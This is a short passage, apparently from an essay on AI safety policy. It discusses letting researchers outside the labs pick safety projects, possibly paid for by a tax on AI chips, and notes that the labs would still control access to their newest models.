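Governments could also let people outside the labs choose the projects. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Outside researchers would have no commercial reason to prefer work that also improved a lab's products. But some of the most important experiments need access to the newest models, and the labs would still control that access.
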